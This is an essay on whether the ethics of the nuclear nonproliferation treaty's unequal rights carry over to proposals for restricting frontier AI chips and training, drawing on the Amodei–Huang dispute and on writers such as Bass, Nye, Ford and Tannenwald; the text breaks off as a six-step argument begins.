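# Moral disanalogies between restricting nuclear weapons and restricting general-purpose AI

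## The nuclear comparison and what it is used to justify

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, allows five states to keep nuclear weapons and commits nearly all others not to acquire them. Some writers on artificial intelligence want a similar regime for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the large-scale training that produces them. Only some states could then develop such systems. Most governments accept the nuclear inequality, which makes the AI proposals seem somewhat more respectable. How much the nuclear example supports them depends on moral disanalogies, which are differences between two cases that remove or weaken a reason that justified conduct in the first. The most obvious candidate is that people use AI mainly for economic and scientific work, while a nuclear bomb is only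 a weapon.

### The quarrel over chip sales

The comparison became a public dispute in January 2026, as the United States moved to let Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, sell its H200 processor to China. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as saying, "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." Amodei gave his reasons that month in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argued that China could use the chips to build a totalitarian state that runs on AI, and possibly to conquer other countries. He also argued that China is several years behind in making such chips in quantity, and that powerful AI will very likely arrive within those years. He would therefore sell the Chinese Communist Party no chips, chip-making tools or data centres.

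Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the comparison "lunacy" in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel tried a milder version, comparing compute (the processing power that chips supply) to enriched uranium, which has both good and bad uses. Huang called that a "lousy analogy". Patel then said that compute "is not a nuclear weapon, but it enables a weapon of a kind", referring to a recent Anthropic model that could find serious flaws in every major operating system. Huang answered that by that logic one might as well restrict microprocessors, memory chips or electricity. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons* reports that he also said, in a guest lecture at Stanford, that a billion people own Nvidia graphics processors and that he recommends them to family and friends but recommends atomic bombs to nobody.

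Both men have money at stake. Huang has put the Chinese AI market at $50 billion, and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. They also disagree less than the slogans suggest. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) describes written remarks to Congress on 1 December 2026 in which Huang accepted that national security requires some boundaries on chip sales.

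Amodei's sentence makes one claim about the goods and another about the buyer. Much of its force comes from the choice of buyer, since most people would object to selling North Korea almost any serious weapon. The NPT follows a different principle, denying the bomb to Sweden and Japan as firmly as to any dictatorship. Sharing Amodei's view of the Chinese government therefore does not by itself give someone a reason to keep frontier AI from Brazil. Huang's replies are uneven too. The one about graphics cards is weak because hardly anyone in this dispute wants to confiscate them from home computers. His remark about electricity is harder to dismiss. Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology, one that can raise productivity across most of an economy, and few people would think it fair for five states to monopolize it.

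### The terms of the NPT

Article IX of the treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five had done so: the United States, the Soviet Union (whose place Russia took), the United Kingdom, France and China. How a state governs itself or treats its neighbours is not part of the definition. The treaty has about 190 parties, and all but these five join as non-nuclear-weapon states. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons, though Israel has not confirmed it. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving, but *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate.

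Four articles set out the bargain. Under Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states undertake not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. Under Article II, the other parties undertake not to receive, make or acquire such weapons, or seek help in making them. Article IV preserves the "inalienable right" of all parties to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, so long as they respect Articles I and II. It also commits parties to share equipment, materials and knowledge if they are able, with due regard for the needs of developing regions. Article VI commits every party, including the five, to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline.

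Excluded states are those that a regime bars from developing a technology that others may keep. Under the nuclear treaty, they give up the weapon in return for access to civil nuclear technology and a promise about the future. The moral defence of the treaty rests partly on what they receive.

Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks compliance. The state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, compare the results with the state's accounts, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits. They aim to notice in good time if a "significant quantity" goes missing, which is roughly the amount a first bomb might need. The IAEA sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. The inspectors can detect a diversion but have no power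 to stop one. The agency's board can report a state to the UN Security Council, whose response depends on politics. The treaty does not oblige the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, although each has opened some civil facilities voluntarily.

The nuclear inspection system took a long time to build. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the model agreement on inspections came thirteen years after the IAEA was founded. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed a secret Iraqi weapons programme that inspectors had missed, the agency drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it.

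Article III also bars parties from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state without safeguards. This bears on Patel's second comparison, because states routinely export low-enriched uranium as reactor fuel to customers under inspection. Comparing chips to bombs supports a rule like Article I, which forbids transfer to anyone, while comparing them to uranium supports supply on conditions. People who use the analogy do not always say which version they mean.

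### What the AI proposals would restrict

Building a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, a lot of research, and a training run, the months-long computation in which the model learns from data. The result is a set of weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, and anyone who obtains the file can copy them. Proposals differ over which of these to control.

Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which participating states would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a country unless a new International AI Agency had found it compliant with the agency's safeguards on frontier training. A handful of participants would be enough, because the supply chain runs through the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and many steps in it depend on a single company. By contrast, each of the dual-use goods (those with both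 peaceful and harmful uses) that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so an excluded state could not rely on a stockpile. Belfield and co-authors estimate that the agreement would cover less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and around one in 400,000 of all chips, so Huang's objection about a billion owners does not apply to it.

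This design is fairer than the NPT in one respect. It has no closed list of privileged states, so any country could qualify by meeting the safeguards. Belfield nonetheless thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely than a universal one, and expects critics to complain of an "unfair divide", as they do about the NPT. Belfield replies that American export controls already cover the whole market and will stay, while the agreement would at least offer a way out of them. That makes the scheme better than the present arrangement for the countries it excludes, but excluding them could still be unfair.

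*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) aims its nonproliferation policy at "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. States would track chips and stop smuggling, guard the weights of the most advanced models against theft, and press AI companies to detect and block malicious use. Great powers would deter one another through what the paper calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Any state that sought dominance through superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Much of the nonproliferation policy can be justified without defending inequality among nations, since a terrorist group has no claim to equal treatment with a state. But pariah states have populations, and those people would share in whatever their state lost by going without the technology.

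A third approach limits training itself. Aaron Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025 that states agree to cap the compute used in any training run and to prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence, until experts agree that methods for controlling such systems work. Finke takes the compute limit as a model and imagines NATO's members and China as the first signatories, pressing other states to join. On paper this is the most equal of the schemes, because every signatory faces the same limit. The details are less even-handed, since Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal so that signatories would have time to stay ahead of an outsider that obtained enough chips for a run at the limit.

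None of these agreements exists, but American export controls do, and they have been spreading beyond China. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) reports that new rules of 16 November 2026 require a licence for exports of AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. McGuire counts the rules among recent steps against smuggling, and a licence requirement falls far short of a ban. Still, these countries did not consent to the rules, whereas the non-nuclear states at least signed the NPT.

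### Building and using

A ban on building frontier models forbids a state from training its own or gathering the means to do so, while a ban on using them forbids it from running or querying any such model, whoever trained it. Many countries have no frontier laboratory, but their hospitals, ministries and software firms buy access to foreign models over the internet. If only building were banned, they would keep that access on whatever terms the models' owners set.

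The NPT bans building and possessing nuclear weapons. None of its articles regulates whether the five nuclear-weapon states may use theirs. Article V even contains an early version of letting states use a technology without building it. In the 1960s, engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions. Under the article, non-nuclear states were to receive the benefits of such explosions without discrimination, at a charge that excluded research and development costs. The idea was abandoned, leaving Article V without practical effect.

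The distinction matters much more for AI, because most of the benefit comes from using models. The proposals respect it to varying degrees. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections partly so that rivals can tell a destabilising project from a data centre that only runs consumer services, and leave the second alone. Scher and colleagues would leave existing AI applications in place. Controls on chips are less selective. As Belfield observes, training frontier models and running finished ones at scale both need advanced chips, so an embargo aimed at the first also limits the second. The November rules go further by barring China from renting large quantities of the chips it may not buy, which closes a route to both training and ordinary use. Possession of stolen or published weights falls between the two categories. The holder has built nothing but can run and alter the model without anyone's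 permission, and most of the worries about building apply.

### What scholars use the comparison for

Most published research on the nuclear analogy uses it for purposes other than moral justification. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history or policy for lessons about AI. They fall into four areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Hatz finds that the comparison supplies concepts, as when Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction, and warnings from past failures. It also widens the range of policies that people are willing to discuss, since serious statesmen in the 1940s considered handing all dangerous nuclear activity to an international body.

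Critics in this literature mainly question whether nuclear-style control would work. They argue that AI is software and hard to detect, that private companies lead its development, that it changes faster than institutions can respond, and that governments share no view of its dangers comparable to the one that followed Hiroshima. Writers on an "IAEA for AI" add that the IAEA itself has had trouble with enforcement. Even when critics note that AI is a general-purpose technology, they do so mainly to argue that the phrase "arms race" fits badly or that a policy would not transfer.

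Some authors do discuss fairness. Emery-Xu and colleagues, one group in the review, warn that a club of advanced states could deepen global stratification, and propose an "NPT+" that would combine limited proliferation with norms of use and shared benefits. Boudreaux and colleagues cite the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to lock in American dominance. They conclude that rivals will not see such a plan for AI as fair, but this is a prediction about how governments will react. A scheme could be justified even if Beijing considered it unfair, and it could wrong the people of excluded countries even if every government that signed it found it acceptable.

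Hatz's method may partly explain the scarcity of moral argument. The search kept only works that engage with a nuclear case or theory and make recommendations about AI, and a purely philosophical paper could easily fail the second test. Hatz's main finding is that differences between the two fields need not reduce the value of comparing them, because a concept or a warning can be useful without a close resemblance, and a concept that fails to transfer is also instructive. This is convincing for the uses Hatz describes, but it does not extend to justification. Someone who says that denying frontier AI to a country is permissible *because* denying it nuclear weapons is permissible needs the AI case to share the features that make the nuclear denial permissible.

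### How a moral argument by analogy works

If restricting nuclear weapons was right, it was because the reasons for doing so outweighed the costs. To extend that conclusion to frontier AI, one has to check whether each reason applies there and how strongly, then look for costs that restricting nuclear weapons did not have. The conclusion extends to AI only if the reasons still outweigh the costs.

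Dynamite and fertiliser offer a simpler comparison. Many governments forbid private citizens to keep dynamite because it can kill a crowd and few people need it at home. Some common fertilisers can also be used to make explosives, so the first reason partly applies to them. The second reason does not apply, because farmers need fertiliser and harvests would fall without it. The case for banning dynamite therefore does not justify banning fertiliser. Some governments instead monitor who buys the most dangerous grades, which addresses the danger without burdening farmers too much.

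A difference between nuclear weapons and AI matters morally only if it affects one of the reasons for restriction. Chips, unlike uranium, give off no radiation, which matters a great deal to an inspector but has no direct bearing on whether a state has a right to own them. Differences can also favour restriction. If frontier AI threatened more people than nuclear weapons do, the case for limiting it could be stronger than the case for limiting nuclear weapons, whatever AI's economic uses.

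Whether a regime is feasible affects whether it is justified, but does not settle the question. A regime that could never work would burden the excluded states without making anyone safer, which is a moral objection as well as a practical one. But even if Belfield is right that a few allied countries could cut off the world's supply of advanced chips, it remains an open question whether doing so would be morally permissible.

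If the analogy between nuclear weapons and AI fails, restricting AI may still be justified, but the NPT's example would not support it. Advocates would have to argue for the restriction directly from the dangers and benefits of AI.

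## What justifies unequal rights to nuclear weapons

The preamble to the NPT refers to the devastation of nuclear war and to the greater danger of one if the weapons spread. It gives no reason why five states should be exempt from a rule that binds the others. Diplomats and philosophers have offered reasons, most of which amount to one of six claims:

- Nuclear weapons kill indiscriminately, so no state has much of a claim to use them.
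- Every additional state that holds them raises the chances of war, accident and theft.
- A state that goes without them is safer if its neighbours do the same.
- Most of the excluded states consented to the arrangement.
- Excluded states can still use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes.
- The inequality is temporary, because the five have promised to pursue disarmament.

The objection that nuclear weapons kill indiscriminately applies to an American bomb as much as a Brazilian one, and taken alone it would lead to a ban for every state. Governments reached that conclusion about chemical and biological weapons. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald points out in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that the treaties on those weapons impose the same bans on all their parties. The danger from additional nuclear states, by contrast, is a reason to stop at the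 current number, even if that leaves some states with the bomb and others without. The remaining claims are about whether the states without it can reasonably accept this inequality.

### Harm and risk

Just war theory, the main Western tradition of thought about the ethics of war, has separate rules for when a state may fight and how it may fight. The rules on how to fight forbid attacks aimed at civilians and harm out of proportion to the military gain. Using a strategic nuclear weapon, the kind that can destroy a city, would break both rules almost regardless of the user's intent. The law is slightly less clear. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally breach the law of armed conflict, but it could not decide whether either would be lawful in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split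 seven to seven, and the court's president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, cast the deciding vote. According to the Carnegie Council, Bedjaoui described the opinion as the product of "a Cornelian dilemma", in which every choice breaks some duty.

Possession is harder to judge than use, because states keep nuclear weapons mainly to threaten with them. Throughout the Cold War, philosophers argued over whether it can be right to threaten something that would be wrong to do. Anthony Kenny thought that once a policy involves mass murder, nobody should go on to ask what good it will do. Gregory Kavka defended deterrence as a way of protecting peace and liberty from the Soviet Union. The theologian Paul Ramsey compared deterrence to tying babies to car bumpers so that people drive carefully. Joseph Nye, who ran nonproliferation policy in the Carter administration, replies in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (2023)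 that citizens today do not suffer the anxiety that those babies would. This reply seems incomplete, since the babies could object to being put at risk even if they felt no anxiety.

If the United States may practise deterrence, there has to be some further reason why Indonesia may not, and the usual one is risk. According to NuclearPolicy101's *International Nuclear Controls* (2021), the NPT's negotiators worried about accidental war and about "catalytic" war, in which a smaller power's conflict draws in the superpowers. Nye argues that as the weapons spread, accidental use becomes more likely, crises become harder to manage because they involve more players, and controls become harder to establish. A country approaching the bomb also enters what Nye calls a "valley of vulnerability", where it has alarmed its enemies but cannot yet deter them, which gives them a motive to attack quickly.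 Some regions also have more coups and civil wars than others, and weaker civilian control of the army.

Other things being equal, a nuclear accident is more likely when more states have the weapons. Suppose, for illustration, that each nuclear-armed state had a one in 1,000 chance every year of setting off a weapon by accident, independently of the others. With today's nine states, the chance of at least one accident in fifty years would be 1 − 0.999⁴⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. With twenty-five, the upper end of what President Kennedy feared in 1963, it would be about 71 per cent. Nye warns against treating nuclear risks as coin flips because people learn, as when the fright of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 made war less likely in 1963. But one state's weapons can also add to the risk by leading another state to build its own, as China's bomb did with India and India's did with Pakistan.

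In a 2005 column in the Taipei Times, Nye argued that third parties are entitled to reject the risk of a North Korean or Iranian bomb because the danger falls on them too. If it fell only on the people of those countries, the decision might be theirs alone. Most of the moral case for nonproliferation depends on this argument. However, the argument does not favour the five recognised nuclear-weapon states as such, since Brazilians never agreed to live with the American and Russian arsenals either.

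### Six arguments for getting the bomb

Defenders of nonproliferation also have to answer the reasons governments give for wanting nuclear weapons. In *Just and Unjust Proliferation*, the Princeton political scientist Gary Bass (2020) examines six of these reasons, because he thinks that people in nuclear-armed countries who ignore them confirm the suspicion that the rich world is arrogant.

The argument from consistency is that if one country may have the bomb, others may too. Bass has five replies:

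- A wrong does not become permissible because someone else has committed it.
- Decent societies restrict dangerous things, as California and Maryland do with flamethrowers, and people can fairly object only if the rules are arbitrary, counterproductive or unfairly discriminatory.
- One breach of a norm is no reason to abandon the norm.
- Equal access is worth having only if the bomb makes a country better off. Had the superpowers destroyed each other in 1962, no foreigner would have complained about missing out.
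- The proper response to an unjust or racist world order is fairer policy from powerful countries, and more bombs would do nothing to reduce poverty or inequality.

Bass also points to where strict consistency leads. Soon after China got the bomb, it proposed to help Indonesia get one.

The flamethrower comparison leaves out what people dislike about the NPT. California's rules apply to everyone in California, whereas the treaty in effect allows only the countries that had nuclear weapons before 1967 to keep them. Bass makes an exception for arbitrary rules and concedes that the present distribution of nuclear weapons is largely arbitrary, so the comparison does not fully answer the complaint. But the complaint is about five countries keeping their weapons, and it does little to show that a sixth should have them.

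Nationalists want the bomb as proof of a country's greatness. Charles de Gaulle saw it as a way to join the great powers, and George Perkovich, in his history of the Indian programme, finds that the wish to repudiate colonialism and show off Indian science mattered more than any definite threat. Bass asks why the rest of humanity, including nations that chose not to have the bomb, should run a risk for one nation's prestige. A country could show its scientific skill just as well by curing a fatal brain disease or landing someone on Mars.

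A more serious version of the nationalist argument appears in Kanti Bajpai's reconstruction of Indian opinion after the country's 1998 tests, which *Reviving Nuclear Ethics* (Doyle 2010) cites. On this view, a people recovering from centuries of dispossession and humiliation has a duty to seek military equality, and the usual scruples about nuclear weapons are minor by comparison. Mars is not much of an answer to this argument, but Bass's point about the risk to everyone else still is, because a history of being wronged does not entitle a state to endanger people who had no part in the wrong.

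Some defenders of the American, British, Indian and Israeli arsenals argue that democracies are safer custodians. They can appeal to Kant, who thought citizens would hesitate to vote for wars they would have to fight and pay for. Bass accepts that elected leaders probably feel more responsible to their people than dictators do, but finds that nuclear weapons remove much of this advantage. A leader may have only minutes to decide on a launch, too little time for a legislature to meet, and Truman did not ask Congress before bombing Hiroshima. Doyle objects that reserving the bomb for democracies means giving up on disarmament, which the three democracies among the five recognized nuclear states promised to pursue, and that this weakens their claim to be the states that respect international law. The same dispute arises over AI whenever someone like Amodei bases a restriction on the buyer's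 form of government.

Bass takes self-defence more seriously. International law lets states defend their territory and independence, and some cannot do so with conventional forces. Israel feared a combined attack by the Arab states. Pakistan, whose army is much smaller than India's, decided to seek the bomb after losing what is now Bangladesh in the 1971 war. Bass objects that some governments are not worth defending. A state's right to defend itself comes from the rights of its people, and North Korea's rulers presided over a famine in the 1990s that killed at least 600,000 of their people. Even a state with a just cause may not destroy cities, and it must have exhausted its other options. For Pakistan, these would include seeking peace in Kashmir, and for Israel, seeking a settlement with the Palestinians.

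A country can rely on an ally's nuclear weapons instead of building its own. Japan and South Korea could build them but rely on American protection. But the protector may not keep its word. Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its soil in exchange for assurances, including Russia's promise in 1994 to respect its borders, and Russia annexed Crimea twenty years later. Robert Kelly (2025), in *Original Version of My Foreign Affairs Essay on South Korean Nuclearization*, expects the United States to be as hesitant in a second Korean war as it has been over Ukraine.

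The argument from peaceful effects extends the logic of deterrence to every state. Kenneth Waltz, its best-known advocate, thought that nuclear weapons would make regional rivals as cautious as they had made the superpowers. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and William Riker calculated that the chance of war between states falls to zero once every state has the bomb. Bass doubts the evidence because states without nuclear weapons have attacked nuclear-armed states five times, including China in Korea in 1950, Egypt and Syria against Israel in 1973, and Argentina in the Falklands in 1982. A nuclear stalemate may even encourage smaller wars, since each side expects the other to avoid escalating. Amartya Sen and Scott Sagan think this helped cause the 1999 Kargil war between India and Pakistan.

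Bass also weighs the risk of nuclear war against the risk of conventional attack. Someone might accept a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war to avoid a 99 per cent chance of conventional attack, and no sensible person would accept a 50 per cent chance of the first to avoid a 50 per cent chance of the second. It is harder to judge a 20 per cent chance of nuclear war against a 60 per cent chance of invasion. Social scientists cannot estimate these probabilities with any confidence, and the gamble recurs with each new nuclear state. Waltz's side does have some evidence, since Nye credits nuclear deterrence with contributing to the longest peace among great powers in about four hundred years. But that record comes from a handful of states, and if governments wrongly relied on it to let the weapons spread, they might have no chance to correct the mistake.

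The last argument is based on the philosopher Michael Walzer's idea of supreme emergency. A state may temporarily set aside the rule against attacking civilians, but only while it both faces an extraordinarily evil enemy and is in real danger of losing. John Rawls, who adopted the idea, thought it excused Britain's bombing of German cities only from the fall of France in June 1940 until the Soviet Union withstood the German invasion in late 1941, or at the latest until Stalingrad. Henry Shue would limit the exception to threats of extermination or enslavement. Bass accepts that such an emergency could justify nuclear threats, but thinks governments will misuse the exception. They may start building nuclear weapons before there is an emergency, and they will probably keep them when it is over, as the United States has done.

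### A standard that nobody meets

Bass uses these criticisms to set a standard for any state that wants strategic nuclear weapons. The least bad candidate would be defending itself in a supreme emergency against a radically illiberal enemy, after trying every reasonable diplomatic and conventional option. Its government would answer to voters, keep the military under firm civilian control and hand over power peacefully. The state would use the weapons only for defence, never for blackmail or prestige, and would not help other countries get them. It would avoid types of weapon that tempt either side to strike first, work actively for peace, and disarm once the emergency had passed.

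On Bass's view, North Korea and Pakistan cannot justify their arsenals because both have spread nuclear technology. Israel comes closest to a justification, given Arab and Iranian threats to destroy it, but Bass would excuse its arsenal only if it had taken every reasonable step towards a settlement. Bass finds no better case for the five nuclear-weapon states. Walzer denied that even Napoleon created a supreme emergency, and Bass does not regard Xi or Putin as more threatening than Napoleon. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, two years after Bass wrote, strengthens the case Ukraine might make for nuclear weapons but hardly strengthens the case for American or French ones. On Bass's view, the nuclear powers lack adequate justification for their arsenals and owe the rest of the world security guarantees, help with regional disputes, support for the IAEA and real steps towards disarmament.

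Bass therefore condemns new nuclear states without endorsing the old ones, which falls short of defending the NPT's inequality. The standard is also hard to follow in practice, as Bass acknowledges, because a state that waited for the emergency before starting work would probably be too late unless it already had a large nuclear industry, as Japan does. The standard would create another inequality if only technologically advanced states could follow it and still survive.

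The standard also doesn't settle what other countries may do to enforce it. Even if a government is wrong to build a bomb, its neighbours may not be entitled to destroy its reactors. *Nuclear Proliferation and Nuclear Entitlement* (Lee 1995) separates the questions of whether proliferation makes the world more dangerous, whether a non-nuclear state may acquire the weapons, and what others may do to stop it. Lee thinks a state that needs the bomb to survive faces a genuine moral dilemma, because it must either risk destruction or threaten innocent people. Outsiders can remove the dilemma by guaranteeing the state's security, which is morally much easier to defend than bombing or starving it into compliance. Lee adds that attempts at prevention need moral scrutiny even if they are futile.

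### The charge of "nuclear apartheid"

India set off five nuclear devices in May 1998. A few months later Jaswant Singh, then an adviser to the Indian prime minister, defended the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, published in *Foreign Affairs* (Singh, 1998). He asked why nuclear weapons should make the five recognized nuclear powers safer but become dangerous in Indian hands. If deterrence works in the West, "by what reasoning will it not work in India?" In his view, the nuclear powers keep their own weapons while they "preach to the have-nots to have even less".

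Singh used the phrase "a sort of international nuclear apartheid" to describe unequal protection by nuclear weapons as well as unequal possession of them. Most countries either had nuclear weapons or were protected by a country that did. NATO, Japan, South Korea, Australia and, by Singh's account, all of the Americas were under a nuclear umbrella, which left only Africa and southern Asia outside. India had called for a halt to testing in 1954, a non-discriminatory treaty in 1965 and the phased elimination of all nuclear weapons in 1988. In 1995 the parties to the NPT extended its original twenty-five-year term indefinitely. Singh thought this made the five arsenals permanently legitimate. India would accept universal disarmament or equal security for everyone, but not a rule that left it with neither.

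Other critics have used the phrase more broadly. K. Subrahmanyam, a leading Indian strategist, spoke of a "nuclear apartheid regime" imposed on the "nonwhite nations of the world". Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over the 1995 conference, saw little hope for nonproliferation in "a world structured by the rules of nuclear apartheid". Iran's ambassador to the IAEA applied the term to an international fuel bank, which he thought would infringe on countries' right to make their own reactor fuel. France, one of the five favoured states, also objected. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, by Norman Dombey, quotes a note from de Gaulle's time in which the French embassy complained that the draft treaty "sanctions the supremacy of some countries" over the others.

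The racial analogy poorly describes who may have the bomb, since China is one of the five and Germany, Sweden and Canada are among the excluded. Singh's point about protection is better, because the regions without a nuclear umbrella were mostly poor and formerly colonised. But it supports extending security to them more than it supports testing bombs. A critic in Himal Southasian argued that India was already safer in 1998 than it had been ten years earlier, and recalled that India's own doctrine had called nuclear deterrence "abhorrent". George Fernandes, the defence minister at the time of the tests, conceded that the bomb was morally unacceptable but denied that the five had any right to say so. Pakistan carried out its own tests within three weeks, which Singh described as predictable and which is the sort of chain reaction that opponents of proliferation fear.

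Tannenwald argues that international rules can impose different requirements on different states, provided that there is "a principled basis" for the difference. In the NPT, that basis is the bargain over disarmament and civil technology. The arrangement loses its legitimacy if the self-interest of a few powerful states replaces the bargain, which she thinks is happening. States without the bomb see a treaty that was supposed to lead to disarmament becoming a way of managing the status quo.

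Tannenwald describes four main grievances among the non-nuclear states. Only nuclear states and their allies benefit from deterrence. The IAEA and the Security Council police the spread of weapons, but no institution polices disarmament. Compulsory inspections apply only to the non-nuclear states. The nuclear powers are also now discouraging others from enriching uranium, which many governments regard as part of their right to peaceful technology. Tannenwald denies that these grievances are excuses for getting the bomb, since many of the governments that raise them don't want one.

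However, a bargain is not automatically a principled basis for unequal rights. A weak state may sign a bad one under pressure because the alternatives are worse. Whether the NPT's terms are fair depends on what terms states would accept if none of them could use its power to get its way.

### When inequality might be acceptable

Nye has tried to answer that question with an argument that Lee traces to *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in which Rawls tests the rules of a society by asking what people would agree to without knowing their own place in it. A government that did not know whether it would be running the United States or Uruguay would presumably prefer a world in which nobody had invented the bomb. But Nye points out in the 2005 column that states have to start from the situation they have inherited. If they had debated the matter in 1939, they might have said that all should have the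 bomb or none. If they had known that Hitler would get it, they might have approved of Roosevelt's decision to build it before the Nazis did. If all states agreed to disarm today, some could cheat, and Nye expects the successful cheats to be secretive authoritarian states.

On this reasoning, impartial governments could accept unequal possession if the nuclear states met certain conditions. Those states would have to hold the weapons only for self-defence and take special care to make their use less likely. They would also have to rely on them to help preserve the independence of all states, not to build empires, and reduce their arsenals as political conditions allowed. Nye judged in 2005 that the NPT came close to reflecting such conditions. That was generous even then, and it is harder to defend now that Russia has used nuclear threats to discourage Western help for Ukraine. In 2023 Nye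 concluded from the war that governments should reinforce the treaty. One could also conclude that at least one of the five nuclear states the treaty recognises has broken the conditions that made its privilege tolerable.

Nye thinks most members stay in the treaty because they believe they would be less safe if more states had the bomb, and because inspections reassure them about their neighbours. He does not think the treaty depends mainly on moral argument. Such states benefit from the rule even though it treats them unequally. According to *Fighting Proliferation*, the Irish proposals behind the treaty's first two articles were based on a similar idea, that the further spread of nuclear weapons endangered states with and without them. Graham and Shaw (1998) report that the same belief contributed to the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995. Thomas Graham led the American government's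 efforts at the extension conference, so he was not a neutral observer, but the extension itself is evidence that many governments thought the treaty worth keeping.

### Ford's reply

In an essay for the Hudson Institute, Christopher Ford calls unfairness "an overrated critique". He observes that the Byzantines kept the recipe for Greek fire secret and that Norse settlers in America refused to let the locals have iron swords, yet their rivals do not seem to have made unfairness a theme of their diplomacy. Nuclear weapons are special because they could destroy humanity, and Ford thinks this weakens the complaint. He argues that an unequal arrangement is good if it prevents such a catastrophe, and that making the distribution fairer by letting more countries have the bomb would be no solution. There may be a moral case against anyone having nuclear weapons, but Ford thinks it concerns their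 danger, not fairness.

Ford also sees a contradiction in the critics' position. They often say nuclear weapons have no real use, but if so, states without them don't lose much. If the weapons are useful, the five nuclear-weapon states will have good reason to keep them.

The historical comparison is the weakest part of this argument, because the Byzantines never asked their neighbours to give up Greek fire by treaty and accept inspections. Non-nuclear states were asked to do something similar under the NPT, and anyone asked to agree to terms will naturally consider whether they are fair. The claim of a contradiction is not much stronger, because a weapon can be useful to each state that has it and still leave everyone worse off when many have it.

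Ford's main argument is stronger. A government that let proliferation cause a nuclear war for the sake of equal treatment would have its priorities badly wrong. But fairness can affect how likely that catastrophe is. Tannenwald worries that the regime will not last if the excluded states come to see it as a tool of the nuclear powers, and Ford concedes that resentment will continue to affect nuclear diplomacy. The size of this effect is uncertain, because conservative critics of arms control argue that India, Iran and North Korea would have wanted the bomb however well the five behaved. Even if they are right, Ford has shown only that an unequal arrangement is better than a catastrophe. If several arrangements would prevent the catastrophe equally well, the fairest is preferable.

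### How much each premise matters

The strongest justification for the NPT is the danger that new nuclear states pose to third parties. Bass, Nye and Ford disagree about much else, but all rely on this argument. Without that danger, outsiders would have little reason to stop a state from running a risk it had chosen for itself. Waltz and his followers dispute that new nuclear states pose this danger, and with only one nuclear war to study, nobody can prove them wrong. The weapon's indiscriminate effects are much less controversial, at least as a reason against using it. They explain why even a small increase in the chance of war is so serious, and why an excluded state cannot complain that it has lost something it was entitled to use.

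Consent is a weaker justification than the NPT's long membership list suggests. It cannot bind the three nuclear-armed states that never joined. Lee and Nacht (2020) consider the treaty effective partly because its members prefer it, but those members may prefer it only to having no treaty. Steven Lee notes that states may have agreed to a strict reading of the NPT and not to the looser one that would let the inequality stand. The argument from consent therefore depends on the promise of disarmament, which is probably the most disputed premise of all. Ford's argument could stand without that promise. Nye would have the five recognized nuclear states reduce their arsenals only as far as stability permits. Doyle accepts that a permanent double standard might be defensible if it made the world much safer, but argues that the excluded states can be justified in tolerating it only temporarily.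 If the five never disarm, the risk to third parties is still a reason to stop other states from acquiring nuclear weapons, but the arrangement becomes hard to call fair.

A country benefits considerably from mutual restraint if its neighbours have also given up nuclear weapons, but much less if one of them is a nuclear-armed enemy.

Philosophers have paid less attention to the premise that peaceful uses stay open, perhaps because it seems easy to satisfy. A country can give up nuclear weapons without closing a factory or a hospital. Bass can tell the excluded states that the bomb would not make them richer, and Ford can treat their complaint as minor, because they are being denied a weapon. Both replies assume that a state and its people lose little, except perhaps in security, by going without the restricted technology. Neither reply would be enough if that technology reduced poverty.

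## The argument that denying AI costs excluded states more than denying bombs

A treaty that let five countries make antibiotics and barred all the others would have few defenders, even though some of the same equipment can grow anthrax. Some critics of AI nonproliferation think that frontier AI resembles antibiotics more than bombs in this respect. They compare the cost of denial in the two cases, meaning what an excluded state and its people lose by going without the technology. In its strongest form, their argument has six steps:

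1. Whoever bars a state from a technology needs a reason strong enough to outweigh what its people lose by going without it.
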